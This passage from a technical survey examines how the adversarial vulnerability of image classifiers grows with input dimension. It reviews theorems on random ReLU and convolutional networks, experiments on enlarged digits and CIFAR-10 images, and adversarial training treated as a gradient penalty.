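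A second theorem in the paper explains why this is possible. The best achievable robustness on copied digits is the same as on the originals, once ε is multiplied by b. A robust classifier for 28 by 28 digits can classify an enlarged digit if each block is first averaged back to one pixel. Averaging shrinks a perturbation of length bε to at most ε, so the combined classifier is just as robust. Conversely, a robust classifier for large digits can classify small ones if each digit is first enlarged, which stretches a perturbation of length ε to bε. Averaging a block gives each of its k = b² copies a weight of 1/k, which is the smallest-norm solution again, now placed in front of a network of any kind.

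Shafahi and colleagues also relate this to their bound. Copying makes all pixels in a block equal, which confines the images to an ever smaller part of the cube and raises U. They write that U grows at exactly the rate at which the exponential term shrinks, so d has no net effect. This is true of the best achievable robustness, but the formula doesn't strictly show it, because exact copies have zero volume, which makes U infinite and the bound vacuous.

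They suggest avoiding infinite densities by adding a little noise to every pixel. With independent noise between −0.05 and 0.05, U grows by a factor of about 10 for each added pixel, while the exponential term at a root-mean-square change of 0.16 shrinks by only about 8% (author's arithmetic). The growth in U therefore far outweighs the effect of d in the formula. The averaging argument is better evidence that any harm from copying is avoidable, because it doesn't require an estimate of U.

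The paper interprets the adversarial training results as a sign that these networks were close to the best possible robustness. The evidence for that is weaker. The curves rose suddenly at a critical ε, as the bound predicts, and they widened in proportion to b. But a mediocre 28 by 28 classifier applied to block-averaged images would produce the same widening.

Another comparison held d nearly constant, using digits enlarged to 56 by 56 (3,136 values) and CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 values). Both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of photographs, whose neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated, which should make U smaller. The experiment is convincing evidence that the data affect vulnerability even when d is fixed. It is weaker evidence that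 a smaller U is the reason, because the photographs are also harder to classify and the argument for a smaller U is informal.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call the findings on copied digits inconclusive because the setting is simple. This criticism is fair when the findings are extended to real photographs, where higher resolution adds new detail. It doesn't affect the averaging argument, which holds for any set of images enlarged by copying.

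### Blaming the data or the classifier

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that accounts based on the spread of the data tend "to incriminate the data". They point out that real images do not fill the cube and become more concentrated as resolution rises, and that higher resolution should intuitively help a classifier. They instead blame the classifier, whose gradients are larger than the task requires. If the data imposed the limit, a better classifier could not solve the problem, but large gradients are a property of a particular network, and another network might avoid them.

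For copied digits, a classifier that is equally robust per pixel exists at every size, so the extra vulnerability of the ordinarily trained networks must come from the networks and their training. Shafahi and colleagues agree, and attribute it to "the weakness of the training process". The two accounts therefore differ less on this experiment than their general explanations suggest.

The weak features of Ribeiro and Schön lead to the other answer. Their example becomes a classification task if y is either 1 or −1, so that the two classes have averages of 1/√d and −1/√d in every feature. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) finds the best possible classifier for two bell-shaped (Gaussian) classes of this kind. Its solution implies that an attacker who can change each feature by ε should move both classes towards each other by that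 amount. Once 1/√d is no greater than ε, the attacker can make the classes coincide, and every classifier is reduced to guessing. With ε = 0.01, this happens at d = 10,000 (author's arithmetic). The classifiers fail because the attacker has removed the signal, not because their weights are large.

Bhagoji and colleagues also estimated how much of the error under attack is unavoidable on real images. If an attacker can turn two images from different classes into the same image, no classifier can get both right. They paired up as many such images as possible to calculate the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The gap between this limit and the error of adversarially trained networks widened as the attacker's budget increased, and it was especially large for CIFAR-10.

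That suggests the networks are responsible for much of the vulnerability that remains after adversarial training. However, the limit comes from a finite sample of images, in which close pairs from different classes are rarer than among all possible images. The true limit may be higher, in which case some of the gap is due to the data.

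## Networks with random weights: growth with the square root of input dimension

Tanay and Griffin's objection depends on training, which aligns the weights with the classes. Before training, the weights are random, and the usual rule for choosing them sets their size according to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues worked out that, under this rule, an untrained network's first-order vulnerability grows as the square root of d rather than in proportion to d, almost regardless of architecture.

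### One neuron with many inputs

A neuron connected to all d pixels of an image multiplies each pixel value by a random weight and adds up the products. If the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance v, the variance of the sum is v times the sum of the squared pixel values, or v × d × r² for an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of r. If v were fixed, the neuron's typical output would grow as √d, and each further layer would enlarge it again. Setting v = 1/d keeps the typical output at r for any input size, so standard initialization schemes make the variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs.

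Weights with variance 1/d have a typical size of 1/√d so, as in the earlier example, their L1 norm is about √d and a sign perturbation shifts the output by about ε√d. Goodfellow and colleagues did not take into account that the average weight shrinks as d grows.

For the shift to stay constant, the weights would have to shrink as 1/d. The output would then shrink to r/√d, and in a deep network the signal would fade before reaching the last layer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that this would make deep networks impossible to train. Smaller weights also wouldn't make the label harder to flip, because the score would shrink along with the shift.

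Copying pixels makes a network with random weights more vulnerable to sign perturbations. If each of d₀ pixels has k copies, then d = k × d₀ and each weight has a typical size of 1/√(k × d₀). The k random weights on one pixel's copies partly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of 1/√d₀, the same as a single weight on the original image, and the scores of clean images keep their usual size. But the absolute values of the k weights add up to about √k times the size of that single weight, so a sign perturbation is √k times as powerful as on the original image (author's derivation). For digits enlarged from 28 to 200 pixels per side, √k is 7.1, whereas the smallest-norm classifier showed no increase.

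### What the theorem assumes

The general theorem concerns paths. A path is a chain of connections from one input value to one class score, passing through one neuron after another. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make five assumptions:

- H1: A ReLU follows every neuron after the input and blocks half of what reaches it, independently of the weights.
- H2: The neurons form layers, and no path crosses the same layer twice.
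- H3: Every weight has mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron it feeds. This is He initialization.
- H4: Weights in different layers are independent.
- H5: Two different weights leaving the same neuron are uncorrelated.

A freshly initialized network satisfies H3 to H5 by design. The factor of 2 in H3 makes up for the half of the signal that the ReLUs block.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved a lemma that justifies H1 for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, even though the weights determine which ReLUs block their input. Flipping the sign of every weight entering a neuron also flips the sign of the neuron's input, which switches its ReLU from passing to blocking or the reverse. When the weights have a symmetric distribution,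 the altered network is as likely as the original. For any fixed image, the gradient therefore has the same distribution as if a coin toss had set each ReLU. Convolutional networks use the same weights at many positions, so their ReLUs are not independent in this way. For them, H1 is an approximation, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe as usually very good.

A further condition, S, requires symmetry between the input values. Each path through the network has a list of how many inputs each neuron along it receives, and every pixel must have the same collection of these lists. Fully connected networks satisfy this exactly. Convolutional networks nearly satisfy it, but pixels near the border have fewer paths. Padding the image with a mirrored or repeated copy of itself reduces this difference. Strided layers, which skip positions, satisfy the condition if their size is a multiple of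 the stride.

### Counting paths

By the chain rule, the gradient of a score with respect to one pixel is a sum over paths. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU along it outputs zero. Since the weights have mean zero, the gradient averages to zero over random draws, so the proof uses the average of its square instead.

Squaring the sum produces the square of each path's contribution, plus cross terms that multiply the contributions of two different paths. Two paths from the same pixel may start out the same, but at some neuron they split and continue along different weights. By H5, the product of those two weights averages to zero. By H2 and H4, nothing else in the cross term depends on them, so the whole term averages to zero. This step also holds for convolutional layers, which reuse weights, because a path still uses only one weight per layer.

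Only the squared terms remain in the sum over paths. At each neuron along a path, the average squared weight is 2/n, where n is the neuron's number of inputs, and the ReLU passes the signal half the time, which gives a factor of 1/n. In a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, a pixel has 100 paths to a given score. Each contributes 1/784 × 1/100, for a total of 1/784. With three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the pixel has a million paths, each contributing 1/784 × 1/1,000,000, and the total is again 1/784 (author's example). Wider or additional layers create more paths but reduce each path's contribution by the same factor. The mean squared gradient per pixel is therefore 1/d, where d is the number of inputs to the first layer.

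(The calculation includes a ReLU after the score itself. Real networks leave it out, which doubles the mean square at every d and so does not affect the growth.)

Each first-layer neuron in a convolutional network is connected to only a small patch of the image, so that layer contributes a factor such as 1/27, for a 3 by 3 colour patch, instead of 1/d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues handle this with a random walk that starts at the score and moves backwards through the network, choosing each time among the current neuron's incoming connections with equal probability. The probability of following a particular path is the product of its 1/n factors, which is also that path's contribution to the mean squared gradient. Every walk ends at a pixel, so the probabilities of all paths add up to 1. The squared L2 norm of the gradient therefore averages 1 for any arrangement of connections. Under Condition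 S, this total is divided equally among the pixels, so each has a mean squared gradient of 1/d.

Without S, the L2 norm still doesn't depend on d, but the L1 norm may grow more slowly than √d. As an extreme example, a network might be connected to only 100 pixels, however large the image. Its gradient would have an L2 norm of about 1 and an L1 norm of at most about 10 (author's example). With S, each gradient entry is typically about 1/√d in size, and the L1 norm is about √d, as for the single neuron.

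### From scores to the loss

The loss gradient at a pixel is a weighted sum of the score gradients. If the network gives the correct class probability q, that class's score gradient has weight 1 − q. Each other class's score gradient is weighted by the probability of that class, with the opposite sign. The score gradients of different classes are uncorrelated, so the mean squared loss gradient is approximately 1/d times the sum of the squared weights.

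With ten classes and equal probabilities, as in a typical untrained network, that sum is 0.90. If the network gives the correct class 99% probability and divides the rest equally, the sum is 0.00011, which makes the typical loss gradient 90 times smaller (author's arithmetic). As long as the probabilities don't change with d, the sum doesn't either, so the loss gradient has the same 1/√d size per pixel as the score gradients.

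Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest on this basis that reducing ordinary errors is a valid defence against adversarial examples. This is plausible when errors fall because the classes move further apart, but it fails when the network only scales up its scores, which flattens the loss around correctly classified images without moving the decision boundary.

### Other norms and other architectures

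When budgets allow the same change per pixel at each image size, first-order vulnerability is proportional to the input dimension d times the typical gradient entry. If entries have size 1/√d, vulnerability grows as √d for every Lp budget. This growth comes entirely from the gradient's L1 norm for an L-infinity budget, and entirely from the budget itself for an L2 budget.

For an L1 budget, the result is formally correct but hard to apply to images. The best first-order attack applies the whole budget to the pixel with the largest gradient. At d = 150,528 and one level per pixel, the budget is 590, so the attack would change one pixel value by 590, although these values only range from 0 to 1 (author's arithmetic). A real attacker would have to spread the budget over at least 590 values.

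The theorem does not cover residual networks, in which a shortcut adds a block's input to its output, because the shortcut's fixed weight of 1 violates H3. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues still expect the principles to carry over, and a simple calculation supports this expectation. If the block alone would preserve the mean squared gradient, adding the shortcut doubles it, so ten blocks multiply it by about 1,000 (author's arithmetic). That factor depends on the number of blocks and not on d, so growth as √d should still hold unless larger images also get deeper networks. Average pooling also violates H3, but its fixed weights make the gradient smaller.

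### The distance to the decision boundary

The square-root theorem describes gradients, but a small perturbation changes the label only if the gradient is large relative to the score. For random ReLU networks without added constants, the results of Bartlett and colleagues let us compare the two. The score of such a network equals the sum of each pixel value times its gradient entry, which is the length of the gradient times the length of the image times the cosine of the angle between them. At a fixed image, the gradient points in a uniformly random direction, so in d dimensions the cosine typically has size about 1/√d.

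Dividing the score by the length of the gradient gives the predicted L2 distance to the decision boundary, where the score is zero. This distance is about ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the L2 norm of the image.

According to the first-order rule, the perturbation shown in the table would be just enough for half of all random networks if the image has a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 (author's arithmetic).

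| d | L2 perturbation as a share of ‖x‖ | Sign perturbation, levels per value |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 2.4% | 3.8 |
| 3,072 | 1.2% | 1.9 |
| 150,528 | 0.17% | 0.28 |

These figures depend on the gradient staying the same from the image to the boundary. A series of theorems since 2020 concerns whether it does.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) give the clearest account in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. They consider networks with one hidden layer of k neurons and images of length √d. The score and the length of the gradient are then both about 1, so the boundary should be about one unit away. They first consider a smooth activation function (the nonlinear function that a neuron applies to its weighted sum), for which the gradient changes by only about 1/√d per unit of distance, ignoring logarithmic factors. The gradient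 therefore hardly changes over one unit, and a substantial change would take a distance of about √d, the length of the image itself. The function may be very complicated at that scale, but the attacker doesn't have to go that far, because a single step along the gradient changes the sign of the score with high probability.

ReLU networks need a different proof because their gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues bound the share of neurons that switch. For a given step of length 1, the expected share is at most about √(2 ln d / d), or 7% at d = 3,072 and 1.3% at d = 150,528 (author's arithmetic). The path to an attacked image can therefore cross many of the region boundaries that *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reported while the gradient stays nearly the same.

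The ReLU proof also implies that the attacker can replace the gradient with the sum of the hidden neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of that neuron's output weight. This direction does not depend on the image, so one perturbation, added or subtracted, works for most images.

### Conditions on width

The theorems for smooth activations require only that the hidden layer's width be less than exponential in d. For ReLU, the width must lie between about d(ln d)² and roughly e^(d^0.24). If the unspecified constants in the ReLU theorem equal 1, no width satisfies both limits even at d = 150,528 (author's arithmetic). The ReLU proof therefore covers sufficiently large inputs and may not apply directly to any ordinary image.

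In experiments in the same paper, Bubeck and colleagues drew random inputs of length √d, varied d and k, and searched for the smallest gradient step that changed the sign of the network's output. They averaged over 100 random networks and 100 inputs for each. Both the required step and the length of the gradient stayed roughly constant as d increased. Since the inputs had length √d, the perturbation shrank relative to the input as 1/√d. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, the search found an adversarial example for every input. The same was true with up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks needed larger d and k. The experiments varied d while keeping the scale of each input value fixed, but they used untrained networks and random points rather than images.

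An earlier theorem, from *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020), covers deeper networks that narrow sharply. It assumes a constant number of fully connected ReLU layers. As d grows, the ratio of each layer's width to the previous layer's must approach zero, while the width of the last hidden layer must grow without limit. For any fixed nonzero input x, there is then, with probability approaching 1, a perturbation no larger than ‖x‖/√d times logarithmic factors that changes the sign of the score.

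The attack follows the gradient continuously, adjusting its direction as it goes, so the proof only requires that the gradient not become too short, rather than that it stay constant. When a layer has far fewer outputs than inputs, there are many ways to change its output in any given direction, even after a large share of its inputs has been switched off. Within the relevant distance, only a few of the neurons that were clearly active can switch off. The gradient's length therefore never falls below a fixed positive constant, and following the gradient far enough must bring the score past zero.

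Daniely and Schacham emphasize that their result, unlike that of Shafahi and colleagues, holds for any distribution of inputs. The network causes the vulnerability, so adversarial examples exist even for tasks that some other classifier could perform robustly. They argue that these cases are the interesting ones because people perform the same tasks without being fooled.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and proved that extreme width does not make these networks more robust. The limit had left that possibility open, though it would have been odd, since very wide networks otherwise behave much like somewhat narrower ones. The theorem for networks with one hidden layer lets d and the width both grow without limit, at any relative rate. The sufficient perturbation has size ‖x‖/√d times a factor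 that may grow arbitrarily slowly. The paper also proves a version for fully connected networks with more layers.

Montanari and Wu's method relies on a weaker property of the network than the earlier proofs. Bubeck and colleagues showed that the gradient is nearly constant in every direction around the image, whereas Montanari and Wu show only that the score changes almost linearly along the gradient. This is difficult to prove because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the score. But it depends on them only through a few combinations, and the remaining part of the weights is independent of these and can be treated as freshly drawn. The method also allows activation functions that are far less regular than the common ones.

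The scale of the input still matters for some of these functions. Montanari and Wu give the example of an activation that is zero until its input exceeds 1. If the image's norm is much smaller than √d, every neuron receives an input close to zero, so the score is zero and small perturbations have no effect. This cannot happen with ReLU, because multiplying the image by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.

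### Depth

Bartlett and colleagues extended the results on ReLU networks to any constant number of fully connected layers, without requiring the layers to narrow. They require the narrowest layer, counting the input, to be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. This condition holds, for example, when every layer's width is polynomial in every other's. A single gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d then changes the sign of the network's output, though the constant factor in this length grows exponentially with the number of layers.

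The proof must show that the gradient is stable for all nearby images at once, which requires checking a fine grid of points around the original image. The narrowest layers are central because they map these points into a space of few dimensions, where a much smaller grid is enough. Even so, the exponent in the proof's width condition is 240 per hidden layer. With the other constants equal to 1, no input of practical size could satisfy this condition (author's arithmetic). The six-layer experiments of Bubeck and colleagues are better evidence about networks of ordinary size.

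A random ReLU network can be too deep to have adversarial examples, because it then gives every input the same label. Bartlett and colleagues proved that such a network is nearly constant if it has at least d³ layers and a suitably large width. With probability at least 0.9, the relative difference between its scores for any two inputs of length 1 is at most about √(ln d / d).

This is because each random ReLU layer brings different inputs closer together in direction. In a wide network, two inputs at right angles are about 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two and 53 after three (author's arithmetic, from a formula in the paper). After enough layers, all inputs point in almost the same direction. For MNIST digits, d³ layers is about 480 million, so this theorem doesn't directly apply to real networks either.

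However, it exposes a limit of the square-root theorem. Depth cancels out in the path calculation, so the gradient of this extremely deep network still has the usual length relative to its score. The first-order rule therefore predicts a boundary at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d. Since there is no boundary, the gradient must change drastically within a very short distance (author's deduction from the two results). The gradient's relative length at a point does not depend on depth, but this independence extends to the distance to the boundary only in moderately deep networks.

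### Convolutional networks since 2025

All these theorems about changing the label concern fully connected networks, but most image classifiers in the experiments are convolutional. Daniely and Schacham conjectured in 2020 that convolutional networks behave the same way. Daniely (2025) proved in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that adversarial examples exist for random convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth and any width. For activation functions that are symmetric about zero, such as the hyperbolic tangent, only the first layer has to be convolutional.

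The proof uses the fact that, in high dimension, nearly all rotations lie close to any set that contains half of them. The points of a high-dimensional cube have the same property. Rotating an input has the same effect on a neuron as rotating the neuron's weights the opposite way, and random weights favour no direction. A small rotation of the input is therefore usually enough to change the label (author's sketch of the idea). The argument is short, but it doesn't provide a method for finding the perturbation, and the distance it guarantees is longer than ‖x‖/√d.

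Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, closed both gaps under stronger conditions. If every input value lies between −1 and 1, one gradient step of constant length changes the sign of the score with probability at least 0.95. If most values are also well away from zero, the image's length ‖x‖ is about √d, so the step is about ‖x‖/√d. In a mostly black digit, most values are near zero, so ‖x‖ is smaller and a step of the same length is a larger fraction of it.

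Their proof again shows that the score is at most a constant, the gradient is at least a constant, and the gradient changes little within the distance required. For the last part, they have to show that a random convolutional layer never stretches an input by more than a constant factor. To do this, they split the image into waves of different frequencies. A convolution acts on each frequency separately, so they can replace one large random matrix with many small ones to which standard results apply.

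The theorem requires constant depth and a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, though the researchers conjecture that the result holds there too. The number of channels, meaning the values stored at each position, must not increase too much from layer to layer. In every layer, including the input, it must also be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. A colour photograph has three channels at any resolution, so it violates this condition once its resolution is high enough (author's observation).

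The next table compares the conditions. The last column gives the perturbation size that each theorem proves sufficient, relative to the input's length and omitting constant factors.

| Theorem | Network and depth | Width | Perturbation relative to ‖x‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected ReLU, constant depth | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the previous one | 1/√d times logarithmic factors |
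| Bubeck and colleagues, smooth | One hidden layer | Less than exponential in d | 1/√d |
| Bubeck and colleagues, ReLU | One hidden layer | Between about d(ln d)² and e^(d^0.24) | 1/√d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected ReLU, constant depth | Narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | 1/√d, with a factor exponential in depth |
| Montanari and Wu | One hidden layer, general activations | Any, if it grows without limit | 1/√d times a factor that grows arbitrarily slowly |
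| Daniely | Convolutional ReLU, constant depth | Any | Larger than 1/√d |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation, constant depth | Limited increase between layers, with a minimum number of channels | 1/√d |

No theorem of this kind could guarantee a sign-changing perturbation much smaller than ‖x‖/√d. Daniely and Mehalel point out that even for a single random linear score, changing the sign takes a perturbation of at least that order with high probability. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021) study how large the perturbation must be for random networks in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*.

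### The limit of results about untrained networks

Petersen and Zech's definition of an adversarial example requires the original label to be correct. An untrained network labels images at random, so most of these perturbations don't qualify. The theorems do show that the labels of a typical random network are extremely sensitive to small changes in the input when d is large.

Training can change this in either direction. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state that their assumptions fail after training, and they present the theorem as an order-of-magnitude estimate to be checked by experiment. In their experiments, the growth persisted after ordinary training. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones.

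There is at least one reason to expect the initial weights to have some lasting effect. If an image contains exact copies of each pixel and the first layer is fully connected, plain gradient descent changes the weights on all copies of a pixel by the same amount. The random differences between those weights therefore survive training, along with the extra L1 norm they cause (author's derivation). A penalty on large weights would gradually remove these differences.

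This literature contains little direct evidence about trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST. They rescaled each digit to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d was exactly 1, and searched for adversarial examples for 1,000 digits. For most of them, gradient descent found one at a distance of a few units. This is the predicted order of magnitude, but the experiment used only one value of d, so it cannot show how the distance changes with input dimension.

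Montanari and Wu cite a proof by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir about trained networks. It shows that ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained to fit their data perfectly, are vulnerable when the number of training examples is at most about √d. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388, and for an MNIST digit it is 28 (author's arithmetic). Image classifiers are usually trained on many thousands of examples, far more than the proof covers.

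## Networks trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images

The square-root theorem applies to networks with random weights, and training could remove, preserve or worsen the growth in vulnerability with input dimension. In 2019, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this by training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images at four sizes, with the same information at each size.

### Four sizes, one architecture

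*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* reports experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a square block. For each size, the researchers trained one network without adversarial training and others with PGD at various budgets.

Every network had eight convolutional layers of 64 channels, each followed by batch normalization (a rescaling step) and a ReLU. After every second convolutional layer, max-pooling kept only the largest value in each 2 by 2 square of neurons. A final pooling step reduced each channel to one number, so the last, fully connected layer had 64 inputs for every image size. All the networks therefore had the same number of parameters, unlike those in Shafahi and colleagues' experiment on copied digits.

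A convolutional filter of fixed size covers a smaller part of the scene when the image is larger. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prevented this with dilated filters, which read values 2, 4 or 8 pixels apart. In the first layer, such a filter reads one pixel from each neighbouring block of copies, so on a clean image it reads the same values as an ordinary filter on the 32 by 32 original.

| Pixels per side | d | Copies of each pixel | Filter spacing | √d, relative to 32 × 32 |
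|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 12,288 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 64 | 8 | 8 |

The attack was PGD from a random starting point, with an L-infinity budget of 0.08% of the pixel range. This is a fifth of one level in an 8-bit image, so saving the attacked image in that format would erase the perturbation. The attacker would need direct access to the numbers that enter the network.

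Such a small budget makes it easier to see vulnerability grow. Vulnerability is a probability, so it can grow eightfold only if it starts below 12.5% (author's arithmetic). Attacks with a budget of 8 levels would probably have fooled the ordinarily trained networks on nearly every image at every size, which would have hidden any growth. According to the notes published with their code, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured vulnerability on test images over the last 20 epochs (passes through the training images).

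### Growth after ordinary training

Without adversarial training, the average L1 norm of the loss gradient on test images grew linearly with √d, and vulnerability increased with it. Accuracy on clean images was the same at all four sizes. The growth that the theorem predicts for random weights therefore persisted after training, even in networks with batch normalization and max pooling, which the theorem does not cover.

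Vulnerability is the more important of the two measurements because it is based on changed labels, so larger scores alone can't explain its increase.

Tanay and Griffin objected that, after training, the score grows as fast as the shift. That does not hold for these networks. They learned the classes equally well at every image size, but those trained on larger images were still easier to fool. In this respect they behaved more like models with random weights than like the smallest-norm linear classifier.

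In the trained networks, the gradient's L1 norm grew approximately as √d, but other details did not match the theory. With random weights, the ratio of the gradient's L1 norm to its L2 norm should grow as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the two norms were proportional at each image size in the trained networks, but √d alone did not explain how their ratio changed between sizes. The relation between gradient norm and vulnerability was the same up to 128 pixels per side and slightly weaker at 256.

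### What copied pixels can and cannot test

Copying pixels increases d but doesn't change the labels, the number of training images or the information in each image. As with the copied digits, the best achievable robustness per pixel also stays the same, so the extra vulnerability must come from the network and its training.

The networks still differ in one way, because pooling does not scale with the image. At 32 by 32, the first pooling step selects from four neurons with different values. At 64 by 64, those four values are identical on a clean image, so the step discards no information. If each pooling step halves the width of the map, the final step selects from 4 positions at the smallest size and 256 at the largest (author's derivation). The equal accuracies suggest that this difference has little effect on clean images, but it could affect how a network responds to an attack.

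An attack can also make copies of the same pixel differ, which never happens in the training data. Clean images at 256 by 256 can vary in at most 3,072 of their 196,608 dimensions, or 1.6%. In a real photograph of that size, neighbouring pixels are similar but not identical, and the fine detail might help either the network or the attacker.

The enlarged images contain no such detail, so they can't show which effect is stronger. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore repeated the test with ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues later tested photographs with 64 to 400 pixels per side.

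### Training images and test images

After about 50 epochs, the gradients on training images began to shrink steadily, and their L1 norm became independent of d even without adversarial training. On test images, the norm instead increased during training and remained proportional to √d. The gap between training and test gradients therefore grew as √d.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that training reduces the network's gradients near the training images, while elsewhere the gradients tend to return to the large values they had at initialization. This is possible only in a nonlinear network, because a linear classifier has the same score gradient everywhere.

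Some of the gap may only reflect the network's confidence. As a network becomes nearly certain about its training images, the loss gradient on them shrinks even if the score gradients stay the same. The loss gradient stays large on test images that the network confidently misclassifies.

Confidence alone does not easily explain why the training gradients stopped depending on d. If the networks were equally confident at every size, all the gradients would shrink by the same factor and still grow as √d. Either the score gradients on training images also stopped depending on d, or the networks for larger images were more confident (author's deduction). Comparing the score gradients directly would help distinguish these explanations.

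The gap matters for defences because a network can appear robust on its training images and still be vulnerable on new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues relate it to a 2018 finding by Schmidt and colleagues that robustness from adversarial training carries over poorly to test images. Schmidt and colleagues proposed using more training data, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest designing networks whose gradients have less freedom to vary. More data would put training images closer to each test image, but it would not stop the gradients from growing with the input dimension d away from the training images.

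### Early stopping

The networks trained on 256 by 256 images became more vulnerable late in training. Their error rate on test images kept falling, but with little or no adversarial training, their test loss began to rise after 40 to 50 epochs, and their gradient norms and vulnerability followed much the same curve.

The loss can rise while accuracy improves because a few confident mistakes add a lot to the average. Suppose there are two classes and the network classifies 90% of test images correctly. The correct class scores 2 higher than the other class on those images and 2 lower on the rest, which gives an average loss of 0.33. Tripling all the scores leaves every predicted label the same but raises the average loss to 0.60 (author's arithmetic).

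Scaling alone would not have raised the measured vulnerability, so something else must also have changed during the late epochs. Clean accuracy was still improving slightly, so the last gains in accuracy came with a considerable loss of robustness.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared networks from the last 20 epochs with those from the 20 epochs that had the lowest test loss. The networks with the lowest test loss, which came from earlier in training, were slightly less accurate but much less vulnerable. Early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out images stops falling, therefore works as a mild defence. The comparison probably overstates the benefit a little because it used test loss to choose the epochs, whereas in practice one would have to use a separate set of images to decide when to stop.

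### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Adversarial training reduces the gradient more directly. Consider one image with clean loss L and input gradient g, and suppose that training gives equal weight to the clean image and its worst perturbation within a budget ε. By the first-order rule, the loss on the attacked image is about

L + ε × (dual norm of g).

The average of the clean and attacked losses is then

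½ × L + ½ × [L + ε × (dual norm of g)] = L + (ε/2) × (dual norm of g).

To first order, training on this equal mix therefore minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the gradient's size. For example, if the clean loss is 0.3, the gradient has L1 norm 5 and ε is 0.1, the attacked loss is 0.8. The average is 0.55, which equals 0.3 + 0.05 × 5. Training only on attacked images, as Mądry and colleagues did, doubles the penalty's weight from ε/2 to ε (author's derivation).

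The penalty applies to the L1 norm of the gradient under an L-infinity budget and to the L2 norm under an L2 budget. The L2 version is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on unseen images rather than to protect against attacks. Random noise produces no such penalty to first order, which is consistent with the poor results of training on noisy digits in 2014.

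Later theory gives the penalty a firmer basis. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper, cites a result by García Trillos and García Trillos that gives an upper bound on the expected loss under attack, using a penalty on the gradient's dual norm. It also cites a proof that, for one type of loss, adversarial training is equivalent to penalising how much the classifier varies across a neighbourhood of each image. The first-order version replaces this variation with the gradient at a single point, which is only accurate if the gradient stays nearly constant within the attack budget.

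### How adversarial training removed the growth

On the enlarged images, increasing the PGD training budget made the gradient norm grow more slowly with √d, until the dependence disappeared. Accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of budgets and began to fall at about the point where the gradient norm had almost stopped depending on d.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues put that point at a training budget of about 0.0005, measured after dividing pixel values by their standard deviation of about 0.2. This is 0.0001 of the pixel range, or a fortieth of a level (author's conversion). This budget is an eighth of the one used to attack the networks and about 300 times smaller than the 8 levels that Mądry and colleagues used in training.

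Adversarial training with larger perturbation budgets soon reduced accuracy substantially. Even then, an attacker could find many adversarial examples that people would not notice. Adversarial training could therefore remove the extra vulnerability of the larger images with little loss of accuracy, but not the vulnerability already present at 32 by 32.

For a given accuracy, adversarially trained networks also had about the same vulnerability at all four image sizes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that PGD training acts as if the network first shrank each image back to 32 by 32. This agrees with Shafahi and colleagues' result on copied digits.

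The gradient penalty helps to explain why this reduces accuracy so little. When copies of the same pixel have weights of opposite sign, a penalty can remove the excess L1 norm without changing the score of any clean image. Any further reduction in the norm must change the scores of clean images, so it may lower accuracy (author's derivation).

This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was equally insensitive to small budgets at 32 by 32, where there are no copies. But neighbouring pixels in ordinary photographs are often nearly equal, so even the smallest networks may have had some excess of the same kind.

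### Replacing attacks with the penalty

If the equivalence held exactly, a network trained with a gradient penalty would be as robust as one trained on attacked images. The 2019 paper *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* reported that such penalties were competitive with adversarial training. Its method estimated the gradient norm from small differences in the loss and trained robust ImageNet networks in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

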